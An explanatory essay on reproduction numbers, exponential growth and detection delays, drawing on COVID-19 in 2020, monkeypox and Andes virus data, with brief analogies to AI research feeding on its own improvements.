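# Why Growth Past a Reproduction Number of One Looks Negligible at First, from Epidemics to AI Research

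## Reproduction numbers and the two quiet periods

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of successors that each event in a chain produces. In an epidemic, the event is an infection, and its successors are the infections that the patient passes on. Reactor physicists use the same measure for neutrons and call it k. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) that helps develop later AI systems. There the event is an improvement, and its successors are the further improvements it makes possible.

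The threshold is R = 1. Below it, a process is subcritical and every chain eventually dies out. Above it, the process is supercritical and a chain can keep growing without outside help. Measles can be on either side of the threshold, depending on vaccination. One patient in an unvaccinated population infects many others, but high vaccination holds R below one and ends chains quickly, as O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018) explain in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*. A fall in vaccination can raise R above one in the same population.

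There may be little to see both before and after the reproduction number passes one. In the first quiet period, before this threshold, chains of transmission keep dying out and cases do not accumulate. Growth is self-sustaining throughout the second quiet period, which starts at the threshold and lasts until the growing quantity is large enough to distinguish from zero or background with the available measurements. The length of this second period depends on how fast the quantity grows and how much it must grow to be detectable.

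### From R to a growth rate

R counts successors and leaves time out. To get a speed one also needs the generation time, T, which is the average time from one infection to the infections it causes. The growth rate, r, is proportional growth per unit of time. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, worked out how the three fit together. Suppose every patient infects others exactly T days after catching the disease. New cases then multiply by R every T days, so R = e^(rT), which rearranges to

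r = ln(R) / T.

The doubling time is ln(2) / r. With a generation time of five days, an R of 2.5 gives a growth rate r of 0.18 per day and a doubling time of just under four days.

Real intervals vary, and the general relation is 1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da, where g(a) is the distribution of transmissions over the days a since infection. In the simplest epidemic model, where patients have a constant chance of recovering each day, this reduces to R = 1 + rT. Variation makes an epidemic grow faster at the same R, because the early transmissions start compounding sooner and more than make up for the late ones. Wallinga and Lipsitch compared different assumptions about the intervals using the 1918 influenza, which grew at a median rate of 0.20 per day in 45 American cities. With a mean interval of 2.85 days, the simplest model gives an R of 1.57, equal intervals give 1.77, and intervals from a study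 of Japanese households give 1.73.

The growth rate r is positive exactly when R is above one, whatever the spread of intervals. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) shows that in a population of different groups, the link between R and r also depends on who meets whom.

How fast cases grow depends as much on generation time as on R. Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, caused a cluster of illness on a cruise ship in 2026. In *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) took an R of 2.12 from an earlier outbreak in Argentina and estimated about 23 days between a patient's first symptoms and those of the person they infect. By the equal-interval formula, cases would double every three weeks. A disease with a five-day generation time and an R of only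 1.2 would grow slightly faster.

### Either side of the threshold

Below the threshold, one case leads on average to R further cases, those lead to R² more, and so on. The whole chain, counting the first case, averages

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

When R is below 1, the average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, which is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Epidemiologists can also use this formula to estimate R from the average size of observed chains. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) did this for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s and found an R of 0.30, or about 1.4 cases per chain. They calculated that at this R, the largest of 100 chains would have a 95% chance of staying under 17 cases, and a chain of 31 would be a near-certain sign that R had risen.

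Case numbers alone are a poorer guide. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith cite reports that human monkeypox cases have risen twentyfold since smallpox was eradicated, and point out that either more spread between people or more infections from animals could explain the rise. If spread between people explained all of it, the chain formula would put R at about 0.97, which is still below one.

Crossing the threshold, however, may barely change the number of cases at first. That number depends on the preceding months, and crossing R = 1 only changes whether it then rises or falls. If a population has 100 new infections in the current generation, the next generation will have about 98 if R is 0.98 and about 102 if R is 1.02. Chance alone moves a count of that size by ten or so, so no surveillance system could tell the two cases apart. After fifty generations, or 250 days at five days each, the first population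 has about 36 new infections per generation and the second about 270.

Cases do not jump suddenly as R passes one. The chain formula, 1/(1 − R), grows without limit as R approaches one, but the cases in a very long chain are spread over very many generations. O'Dea and colleagues describe how disturbances fade more and more slowly as a system nears the threshold from below. Just above the threshold, disturbances grow just as slowly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same smooth transition in a model with an R for AI research, where a process that has just become supercritical may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

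### The length of the second quiet period

Suppose growth starts from N₀ new cases per generation, and surveillance can pick out the disease once there are D. D is the detection level. Cases after t days number N₀e^(rt), and setting this equal to D gives the length of the quiet:

t = ln(D / N₀) / r.

With equal intervals this becomes T × ln(D / N₀) / ln(R). Going from 10 cases to 10,000 is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, at any R. What varies is the time each doubling takes. For a five-day generation time:

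| R | Doubling time | Time from 10 cases to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.8 days | 38 days |
| 1.5 | 8.5 days | 85 days |
| 1.3 | 13 days | 132 days |
| 1.1 | 36 days | 362 days |
| 1.01 | 348 days | 9.5 years |

The top row roughly matches COVID-19 in early 2020. Further down, the wait grows quickly. Near the threshold, ln(R) is almost equal to R − 1, so halving R − 1 roughly doubles the quiet period. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2020), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, used a more realistic distribution of transmission times with a mean of 5.5 days and got similar doubling times, about 4 days at R = 2.9 and 14 days at R = 1.3.

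The assumption about intervals matters most when growth is fast. Under the simplest epidemic model, the 38 days at R = 2.5 shrink to 23, but the 362 days at R = 1.1 shrink only to 345.

The detection level depends on the disease as well as on the instruments. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, simulated outbreaks in which a system notices each infected person with some probability p, raises the alarm after d such people, and needs g generations between infection and result. The average number of infections by the time of the alarm is then approximately

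d × R^g / p.

The factor R^g accounts for the outbreak's growth while the samples are on their way. Suppose a system needs ten hospital admissions to raise the alarm, 5% of infected people go to hospital, and the delay is two generations. It raises the alarm at about 240 infections if R is 1.1, and at 1,250 if R is 2.5. Faster growth raises the effective detection level but shortens the time taken to reach it.

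The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus offers a check. British laboratories first sequenced it from a sample taken on 20 September 2020, when about one infection in a hundred was being sequenced, by the estimates Czuppon and colleagues used. With an R of 1.5, their simulations put the first sample on average 46 days after the first infection, by which time about 159 people had caught the variant. The formula of Liu and colleagues, with the same sampling rate and a week's delay, gives almost the same number. The standard deviations are large, at about 20 days for the date and 158 for the number of infections. Much of this uncertainty comes from chance in which patients the laboratories sampled.

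### Chance extinction

R is an average, and a chain that starts with one person can fail even when the average is comfortably above one. In the simplest model a patient has, at every moment, a fixed chance of infecting someone and a fixed chance of recovering, in the ratio R to 1. The next event is therefore a recovery with probability 1/(1 + R) and a new infection with probability R/(1 + R). Call q the probability that the chain dies out. A recovery ends it at once. A new infection leaves two patients, and both of their chains must then fail, which happens with probability q². So

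q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R),

an equation with two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R. Above the threshold the smaller one applies. At R = 2.5, 40% of chains die out by chance, and at R = 1.1 the figure is 91%.

A chain that dies out early is therefore weak evidence that R is below one. Its size doesn't help either, because in this model the chains that die out at R = 1.1 have exactly the same distribution of sizes as chains at R = 0.91. Ten separate introductions would all fail about 39% of the time at R = 1.1, but only about 0.01% of the time at R = 2.5. Ten failures in a row would thus be strong evidence against an R of 2.5 but only weak evidence against an R of 1.1.

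Uneven transmission weakens the evidence further. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, compared the numbers of imported and local cases across countries and concluded that around 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. If so, most imported cases infect nobody. In the extinction calculation, that much unevenness raises the chance that an introduction fails at R = 2.5 from 40% to about 86%, so ten introductions in a row would all fail more than one time in five.

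For Andes virus, chance and slow growth combine. In a model by Marziano and colleagues, over 70% of outbreaks from a single case died out within four months without countermeasures, although R was above two. About 75% had fewer than 50 cases by then. When the researchers removed superspreading but kept R the same, that share fell to around 45%. These figures are based on data from one small outbreak, for which plausible values of R run from 1.24 to 3.35, but the pattern does not depend on the exact value. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, conclude that a population can be at risk of a major outbreak for a long time while it sees only small clusters of cases. They were writing about an R that rises gradually, which itself lengthens the wait.

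Chance also works in the other direction, because most chains that survive had a lucky start and so run ahead of the average curve. Czuppon and colleagues correct for this by dividing the expected size of the outbreak by the probability of survival. For ten initial cases at R = 1.1, the correction is a factor of about 1.6, which shortens the year in the table by nearly a month. Because of these lucky starts, estimates of R from the first weeks of a surviving outbreak also tend to be too high.

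### Warning time and the end of exponential growth

Warning time is the time between detection and the point at which the growing quantity does serious harm or can no longer be controlled. If growth is exponential, detection comes at D cases and serious harm begins at H, the warning time is ln(H / D) / r. For example, if detection comes at 10,000 new cases per generation and serious harm at a million, the warning time is 25 days at R = 2.5 and about eight months at R = 1.1.

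Better instruments lower the detection level D, but the logarithm makes the gain small. Halving D brings detection forward by exactly one doubling time, and cutting it tenfold brings detection forward by a little over three. Liu and colleagues estimated that about 3,400 people in Wuhan had caught COVID-19 by the time doctors identified it. They estimated that routine testing of hospital patients with severe infections would have found it at about 2,300 cases, 0.4 weeks earlier. For HIV/AIDS, which spreads far more slowly, they estimated that hospital monitoring could have brought detection forward by up to 110 weeks.

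Sensitive measurement therefore helps most when growth is slow, which is also when the quiet period is longest. But a slow start gives a long warning only if R stays the same. If R rises from 1.1 to 2.5 around the time of detection, the eight months shrink to 25 days.

None of these formulas holds indefinitely. In the standard epidemic model, R falls in proportion to the share of the population still susceptible, and new infections stop growing once that share is down to one divided by the original R. With an original R of 2.5, this happens after 60% of people have caught the disease, but with 1.1 it happens after only 9% have. The slow example in the table therefore applies only to a large population. In a closed city of a million people, an epidemic with an R of 1.1 would peak at about 4,300 people infected at once and never reach 10,000. In a country of 60 million, the exponential formula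 would still be accurate at 10,000. Burtsev's model of AI research has a similar limit, because further progress becomes harder as capability advances, which can bring R back below one.

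## COVID-19 in the United States and Europe, January to March 2020

R was already well above one when infected travellers first brought COVID-19 to the United States and Europe. In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021) estimated that it was 2.4 to 2.8 across American states and European countries before control measures began. The first months of 2020 therefore show the second quiet period without the first. Infections doubled about every four days, but official figures showed only scattered cases for more than a month.

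### Infections and reported cases

By 12 March 2020, the day before the US government declared a national emergency, American authorities had counted 1,514 cases and 39 deaths from local transmission. In *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020) used the deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus. They simulated its spread as a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others. Each simulation began with the 153 known imported cases, plus an estimated number that authorities had missed. The researchers took R, the generation time and the risk of death from earlier studies. The two remaining unknowns were the share of symptomatic imported cases that authorities had detected and the infectiousness of people without symptoms. The researchers fitted both to the 39 deaths.

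The median estimate was 108,689 local infections by 12 March, or about 70 for every reported case, with a 95% interval from 1,023 to 14.2 million. Much of that width comes from uncertainty about R, which could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.6 to 3.9. One infection leads to about 110 new ones in the tenth generation at the lower value and about 800,000 at the higher, and a total of 39 deaths is too few to rule out much of that range. The study is stronger evidence that the official count was far too low than it is for any particular total. Infections exceeded the number of reported cases in about 96% of the simulations and exceeded 10,000 in 82.5%.

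Most of these infections were recent. The median estimate of new infections on 12 March alone was 17,122, about 16% of the total to date. Under steady exponential growth, that share implies a doubling time of four days. About half of all infections would have happened since 8 March, 70% in the previous week and 90% in the previous two weeks. In early February, the model's estimate was 100 or fewer new infections a day nationwide.

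The table projects this growth backwards from 12 March, so its infection figures are only as accurate as the model's medians. The last column draws mainly on *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The entry on flu-like illness comes from the University of Washington's *Surges in influenza-like illness may herald next pandemic*.

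| Date | New infections that day | Infections so far | What American authorities could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 20 | 130 | Only cases linked to travel from China |
| 9 February | 70 | 440 | The same; a Californian had died of COVID-19 on 6 February, but nobody yet knew the cause |
| 16 February | 230 | 1,500 | No rise in emergency visits |
| 23 February | 770 | 4,900 | 14 cases since 21 January, all linked to travel from China |
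| 1 March | 2,600 | 16,000 | First two cases without a travel link, on 26 and 28 February; first reported local death, on 29 February |
| 8 March | 8,600 | 55,000 | More testing and more cases; national figures for flu-like illness still unremarkable |
| 12 March | 17,000 | 109,000 | 1,514 local cases and 39 deaths |

Davis and colleagues reached similar numbers from different evidence. Their model uses population and travel data to simulate the pandemic worldwide, and they calibrated it on the early cases that travellers carried out of China. In each simulated history, they recorded the first date on which each state and country had at least ten new local infections a day, because an outbreak that large is very unlikely to die out by chance. At that rate, about 40 people have caught the virus within the last generation. Even if transmission is so uneven that 86% of the chains started by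 a single person die out, all 40 chains would die out only about one time in 400.

By the median estimates, California reached this point in the week of 19 January and New York in the week of 2 February. Italy, Britain, France and Germany reached it around the end of January. These dates are uncertain by several weeks, and the 90% range for Italy runs from the week of 6 January to the week of 30 January. Doubling or halving the threshold of ten infections moves the dates by only three to five days. Spread in California may have become self-sustaining in the same week that the United States confirmed its first case, in a traveller in Washington State.

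Davis and colleagues estimate that by 8 March surveillance had detected 9 in 1,000 infections in the United States (90% interval 1 to 35) and 35 in 1,000 in Europe (4 to 90). By 14 March the estimates had risen to 17 and 77 in 1,000. Dividing the 1,514 American cases of 12 March by the two American detection rates gives between about 90,000 and 170,000 infections, close to the median of Perkins and colleagues. In more recent simulations of over 300 American metropolitan areas, described in Columbia University's *Study examines how last two respiratory pandemics rapidly spread through cities*, the virus was also circulating widely in most of them within weeks, before early case detection.

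### Stored samples and hospital records

Jorden and colleagues looked for early spread directly and found very little. Emergency departments in 14 counties with early outbreaks recorded no substantial rise in COVID-like illness before 28 February. Laboratories tested about 11,000 stored respiratory samples collected from 1 January onward and found no virus in any collected before 20 February. Genetic differences among early viruses from the Seattle area suggest that most descended from a single ancestor that existed at some time between 18 January and 9 February. Jorden and colleagues conclude that limited local transmission probably began in late January or early February.

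These findings are compatible with the model estimates, because even a few thousand infections are hard to detect in a country of 330 million people. If everyone in the table's figure of 1,500 infections for 16 February had still been carrying the virus, they would have made up one American in 220,000. Patients with a cough or fever are more likely to carry it than the average person, but even at fifty times the average rate, only about one such patient in 4,400 would have tested positive. The largest set of stored samples came from the Seattle Flu Study, which had been monitoring respiratory illness in the area since 2018. It had 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February, most of them from weeks when infections were even rarer, so a complete absence of positives is unsurprising.

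In the week from 21 February, 8 of the study's 1,255 samples (0.6%) were positive. In the following week, 29 of 1,862 (1.6%) were positive.

New York followed a similar course. Hernandez, Gonzalez-Reiche and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave*, tested 3,040 stored swabs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in pools of ten. Five pools from mid-January to 1 February contained faint traces of viral material, and the pools from the next three weeks contained none. Then 5.4% of pools were positive in the week ending 29 February, and 33.3% were positive the week after. If infections were scattered at random among the swabs, the share of infected patients rose from about 0.6% to 4% in a week. The exact speed is uncertain because only three pools were positive in the first of those weeks and nine in the second. The January traces were too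 faint to yield complete genomes, so the researchers could not tell whether those infections led to the March outbreak or belonged to chains of transmission that died out.

Estimates of when sustained spread began still differ. The model of Davis and colleagues puts it in the second half of January in California, whereas Jorden and colleagues think the first lasting American chain could have begun as late as early February. The two ranges overlap. Most of the stored samples came from Washington State, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin, so they contain little information about California. One piece of evidence in the CDC report favours the earlier date. The woman who died on 6 February lived in Santa Clara County, California. She fell ill on 31 January and had not travelled abroad in the weeks before, so she must have been infected locally in January. A man in the same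 county, with no connection to her, died at home between 13 and 17 February.

### Why the early spread was hard to see

Small numbers of infections are enough to explain why the spread went unnoticed until about the middle of February. The Seattle Flu Study found eight positives in the week from 21 February. Going from one positive to eight takes three doublings, so with a doubling time of four or five days, a study of that size was unlikely to find even one before about 10 February. Less specific measurements needed many more infections to show a change. According to the University of Washington, figures for flu-like illness in the United States and Britain first stood out in the week of 9 March, by which time tens of thousands of Americans had caught the virus. The same analysis found unusual rises in Peru, the Philippines, Poland and Spain as early as the week of 13 January. The researchers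 suggest that these may have been undetected COVID-19, but influenza can produce the same signal.

Blood tests for antibodies would not have helped either. Jorden and colleagues give the example of a survey in the Seattle area, which has 3.5 million people, after the first 3,500 infections, when one person in a thousand would have antibodies. A test that wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of uninfected people would produce ten false positives for every true one. This error rate does not depend on the size of the outbreak, so it determines how large an outbreak must be for such a survey to detect it.

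From the middle of February, US testing rules unnecessarily prolonged the quiet period. Until 27 February, the United States tested only close contacts of confirmed cases and people who had recently travelled to China. If one infected traveller went undetected, nobody in the resulting chain of infection qualified for a test. In the formula for the size of an outbreak at detection, d × R^g / p, these rules put p, the chance of noticing an infected person, close to zero. Faster growth then makes no difference to when the outbreak is detected, because almost none of the infections can be noticed.

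Perkins and colleagues compared daily reported local cases with the number of symptomatic infections in their simulations. The share detected fell through February to a low of 1.5% on the 24th (95% interval 0.1% to 46.5%), while testing stayed roughly constant and infections multiplied. Detection remained below 10% for about a month and had recovered to about 18% by 12 March, again with a very wide interval. Authorities detected a much larger share of imported symptomatic infections, with a median estimate of 45%. Assuming the same rate for local cases would have produced an estimate of only about 6,050 infections by 12 March, instead of 108,689.

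The rules also targeted the wrong travellers. In Davis and colleagues' simulations, arrivals from mainland China helped to start the first American and European outbreaks in January but contributed little afterwards. By the end of April, 69% of the infections brought into California had come from other parts of the United States. Hernandez and colleagues found that most of the early virus genomes from New York belonged to a branch that had been circulating mainly in Europe.

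Less restrictive testing found local spread almost at once. The Seattle Flu Study began testing for the new virus in late February and had its first positive on February 28, from a sample taken four days earlier. Its stored samples show that it could have found the virus about a week sooner if it had been testing all along. In places without such a study, late testing probably delayed detection by more than a week.

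In Britain, too, limited testing and inadequate surveillance prevented decision makers from appreciating how far the virus was spreading undetected, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates.

Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections, but they come later. Perkins and colleagues assumed that 1.4% of people with symptoms die and that 43% of infected people never have symptoms, which makes the risk of death about 0.8% per infection. If people died as soon as they were infected, 39 deaths would imply about 5,000 infections. In the model, however, death came an average of about 23 days after infection, and the epidemic kept doubling in the meantime. The model's median estimate was that infections up to 12 March would cause another 827 deaths, so the 39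 reported deaths were only about one in 22 of the eventual total. Multiplying 5,000 by 22 gives about 110,000 infections, in line with the full model's estimate.

At the same ratio of nearly 3,000 infections for each death so far, the two February deaths in California would correspond to more than 5,000 infections by 17 February, compared with fewer than 2,000 in the table. Two deaths are too few to show that the table is wrong, but they are another hint that spread in California began early.

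In the model, reported cases also lagged infections, by about 11 days on average, and people without symptoms mostly went uncounted. By a rough calculation from these assumptions, the count on 12 March would have covered only about a tenth of all infections even if authorities had tested everyone who fell ill. The actual count covered 1.4%. Delay and symptomless infections therefore reduced the count about tenfold, and missing tests reduced it about sevenfold more. In late February, when authorities were missing more than 98% of symptomatic infections, the lack of tests was the larger problem.

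Under these conditions, one reported case implied many more infections. Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023), in *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, calculated the chance that a county with a given number of reported cases already had a growing epidemic. They simulated outbreaks starting from one infected person, using a value of R for each county and assuming that each infection had a 10% chance of being detected. For counties with a single reported case by 16 March, the chance of a growing epidemic averaged 71%. At an R of 1.1, the chance after the first reported case would have been only 13%.

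Javan and colleagues also estimated that, at their median R of 2.8, an epidemic passed 1,000 infections 3.4 weeks after a county's first reported case, but only 1.5 weeks after its tenth. A county that waited for nine more cases to be sure would have lost more than half of those 3.4 weeks. The model leaves out repeated arrivals of infected travellers, which can produce several reported cases without any local spread, so the 71% estimate may be too high for some counties. But it is too low if authorities were detecting closer to 1% of infections than 10%, as Davis and colleagues estimate.

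### Estimates of the Wuhan outbreak from exported cases

Some epidemiologists saw early that the official numbers were much too small. They estimated the size of the outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where the pandemic began, from the few infected travellers found abroad. Imperial College London published the first of a series of such estimates on 17 January, in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020). By then Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases, Thailand two and Japan one.

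The calculation fits on a few lines. About 3,301 international passengers left Wuhan's airport each day, and the airport served some 19 million people. A patient spent about ten days between infection and detection, and could have flown abroad on any of them. The chance that a given case would turn up overseas was therefore

3,301 / 19,000,000 × 10 ≈ 0.0017,

or about one in 575. Three cases abroad then imply about 3 × 575, or roughly 1,700 cases in Wuhan. The published figure was 1,723, with a 95% interval from 427 to 4,471.

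Three travellers are a small sample, but they were enough to reject the official count of 41 cases in Wuhan. If that count had been right, the chance of three or more cases appearing abroad would have been less than one in 10,000. When Imai and colleagues assumed only two exported cases, the lower end of the interval was still 190, more than four times the number then reported. They counted only patients ill enough to need hospital care, so the number of infections was higher still. The estimate could have been too high, mainly because it assumed that infected people travelled no more than others. The researchers mention that some patients might have flown abroad for treatment, or that the first people exposed might have been wealthier than average.

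A second report from the group, also called *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), followed on 22 January. Seven exported cases with symptoms by 18 January were now known, and the estimate had risen to 4,000, with a range from 1,000 to 9,700. The report includes a warning against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in six days. Seven cases, some with uncertain dates, were enough for a fair estimate of the outbreak's size but gave almost no information about how fast it was growing. On 24 January, Nishiura, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Extent of Transmission of Novel Coronavirus in Wuhan, China, 2020*, used 13 exported cases to estimate 5,502 cases in China.

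Wuhan's official count on 26 January was 618, according to *Estimating the Unreported Number of Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Cases in China*. Estimates of total infections were much larger. At a media conference in Hong Kong on 27 January, Leung and Wu (2020) presented *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak*, which estimated that 43,590 people had caught the virus in Wuhan by 25 January, of whom 25,630 already had symptoms. Four days later the same team published a revised estimate for the same date in *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread* (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020). It put infections in the Wuhan region at 75,815, with a 95% interval from 37,304 to 130,330.

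The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Imperial group estimated the number of patients with moderate or severe illness, while the Hong Kong team estimated all infections, including those in people who were not yet ill. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* used another transmission model and gave 21,022 infections in Wuhan between 1 and 22 January, which is broadly consistent with the lower Hong Kong figure after adding a few more days of growth. The Hong Kong estimate nearly doubled within a week, which shows how much the results depended on modelling choices. All the estimates were still many times higher than the number of confirmed cases, and all the teams had them within two weeks of the first exported cases becoming public.

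The growth rate was harder to estimate than R. Wu and colleagues estimated R at 2.68, which later work supports, but their doubling time of 6.4 days rested on the assumption that successive cases were 8.4 days apart, as in SARS, a related disease. With a generation time of five days, the equal-interval formula gives a doubling time of 3.5 days at the same R. Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022), in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, later used almost exactly that value to simulate the first weeks in Wuhan. Over 30 days, cases grow about 26-fold if they double every 6.4 days and about 380-fold if they double every 3.5 days.

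The virus had also spread unnoticed in Wuhan at first. Pekar and colleagues date the first human infection to around 18 November 2019, though it could have been up to three or four weeks earlier or later. The first known patient fell ill on 10 December, and the World Health Organization learned of the outbreak on 31 December, about six weeks after the estimated start.

By the end of January, researchers had good evidence that the virus's spread was self-sustaining and that many infected people had left Wuhan. Wu and colleagues warned on 31 January that large cities overseas could become centres of the outbreak unless governments immediately took substantial measures. The United States probably had fewer than 100 new infections a day at the time. The researchers based their warning on R and the number of travellers, which gave grounds for it sooner than any count of American cases could have.

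Testing travellers from China gave useful information about the outbreak there but very little about infections in the countries doing the testing. Epidemiologists knew roughly what fraction of Wuhan's population flew abroad, so they could infer several hundred other cases from each exported one. They had no comparable sample of people infected in Seattle or Milan.

### The cost of a week's delay

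While growth is exponential, the harm from a delay depends on the doubling time. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of the first wave in Spain, gives the general rule that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections and deaths. With a doubling time of four days, acting one week earlier would cut them by about 70%, and acting two weeks earlier by about 91%.

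Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman made a more detailed estimate for the United States in Columbia University's *COVID-19 Projections*. They used reported cases, deaths and movement data to estimate how transmission fell from 15 March onwards, then simulated the epidemic with the same fall beginning on 8 March or 1 March. In the simulations, the 8 March start avoided 53% of confirmed cases and 49% of reported deaths up to 3 May, or 32,335 deaths. The 1 March start avoided 91% of both, including 59,351 deaths. In the New York metropolitan area, where the outbreak was further along, starting one week earlier prevented 78% of deaths and starting two weeks earlier prevented 97%.

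These figures are based on the assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well earlier. That is doubtful for 1 March, the day after the country reported its first local death. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty, economic concerns and low awareness of the risk could have delayed action or weakened compliance. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of their preprint, adds that the model treats all control measures as a single package, so it cannot show which ones mattered, and that the results apply mainly to densely populated areas.

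Estimates for England are of a similar size, but they depend on whether voluntary distancing is moved along with the lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* moves both voluntary distancing and the lockdown of 23 March, and finds 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June if they start one week earlier and 93% fewer if they start two weeks earlier. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* moves only the lockdown, and finds that starting it a week earlier reduces deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, while starting it a week later raises them to 132,800. It makes sense that moving only the lockdown has a smaller benefit, since people had begun to reduce their contacts before it started and growth had probably already slowed.

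The UK Covid-19 Inquiry adopted the resulting figure of about 23,000 fewer deaths, which covers only the period to 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the inquiry did not suggest an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic. An earlier lockdown would have left more people susceptible, and in the English model this could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come sooner.

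## Diseases that drift slowly past the threshold

When COVID-19 reached the United States and Europe, R was already above two. For other diseases, R can take years to rise past one, as vaccination declines, births add children without immunity, or a virus evolves to spread more easily. Growth then starts at a rate of zero and from however few infections remain after the first quiet period, both of which make the second quiet period longer.

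### A growth rate that rises through zero

Suppose the growth rate r rises by s every year and passes zero at time t = 0, so that r = s·t. Adding up the growth since the crossing gives the number of infections:

N(t) = N(0) × e^(s·t²/2).

The exponent is proportional to t², rather than to t as it would be with a constant growth rate, so only a quarter of the doublings happen in the first half of the wait. If s is 0.5 per year per year, infections grow about 5.6-fold in the first 2.6 years and 1,000-fold in 5.3 years.

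The table applies this to a disease with a generation time of 11 days, about the same as measles. Here, s = 0.5 means R rises by only about 0.015 a year.

| Years since the crossing | R | Doubling time | Infections relative to the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 17 months | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 8 months | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 5.5 months | 9.5 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 4 months | 55 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 3.3 months | 520 |
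| 6 | 1.09 | 2.8 months | 8,100 |

Someone who measured the growth rate at the 1,000-fold point and assumed it had always been the same would estimate that the crossing happened 2.6 years earlier, which is half the true time. The long quiet period is followed by little warning, because the next hundredfold increase takes only another 1.5 years. The same arithmetic applies to anything whose growth rate rises steadily, including improvements in AI research.

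The formula also works before the crossing, when t is negative and infections are falling. Because it depends on t only through t², the curve is symmetric around the crossing. Without new introductions, a quantity that shrank for T years before the crossing takes T years after it to regain its starting size. With s = 0.5, three years of decline cut infections 9.5-fold, and they do not return to their old level until three years after R passes one. Reaching 1,000 times that level takes 6.1 years from the crossing, or 7.3 years if the decline lasted five years.

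In practice, a long decline usually ends in extinction. Five years of decline would reduce the number of people infected from 100 to an average of 0.2, and a disease that has died out cannot come back by itself. Introductions from outside put a lower limit on the average. If they arrive at a steady rate, the average number of people infected at the crossing is √(π/(2s)) times the number of introductions per year, or about 1.8 times when s = 0.5. In the example that starts with 100 people infected five years before the crossing, one introduction a year brings the average back to 100 in 3.6 years after the crossing instead of five, and ten a year bring it back in 2.1.

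### Waiting for an introduction that spreads

These curves are averages. When R is barely above one, most chains of infection die out by chance, so a large outbreak starts only once an introduced case sets off a chain that survives. The time between R passing one and the first large outbreak is called the bifurcation delay, after "bifurcation", the mathematical term for a point where a system's behaviour changes in kind.

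Dibble and colleagues studied this delay in simulated populations that started with 100 to 10,000 people, using infectious periods of 5 to 41 days. Transmission rose at a constant rate, and people occasionally caught the disease from outside the population. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each of 7,200 combinations of settings. A simulation ended when the disease had used up enough susceptible people to stop growing, at least 15% of the population had recovered, and at least 2.5% were infected at the same time. The researchers measured the delay up to the last moment before the outbreak when nobody was infected, so it doesn't include the time the outbreak then took to grow.

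Two quantities largely determine the delay: the number of introductions per year, a, and the yearly rise in R, b. In the simplest case, an introduction t years after the crossing starts a lasting chain with probability 1 − 1/R, which is about b·t while R is close to one. The yearly risk of an outbreak is then a·b·t, and the probability that none has started yet is roughly

e^(−a·b·t²/2).

The chance that an outbreak has started by time t again depends on t². Half of all populations have their outbreak within about 1.18/√(a·b) years. Suppose R rises by 0.015 a year, as in the table. With 40 introductions a year, the median delay is 1.5 years, and nearly all of the roughly 60 introductions in that time fail. With one introduction a year, the median delay is about ten years, and by then R has reached 1.15.

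In the simulations, the delay was shorter when introductions were more frequent, the population was larger, the infectious period was longer or transmission rose faster. When introductions were rare, the delay depended most on their frequency, because R had usually risen high enough for an outbreak by the time one arrived. When introductions were frequent, the delay depended more on the rise in R, and a population would probably have several small outbreaks before a large one. The simulated delays tended to be longer than the formula predicts, which Dibble and colleagues attribute largely to their strict definition of a large outbreak.

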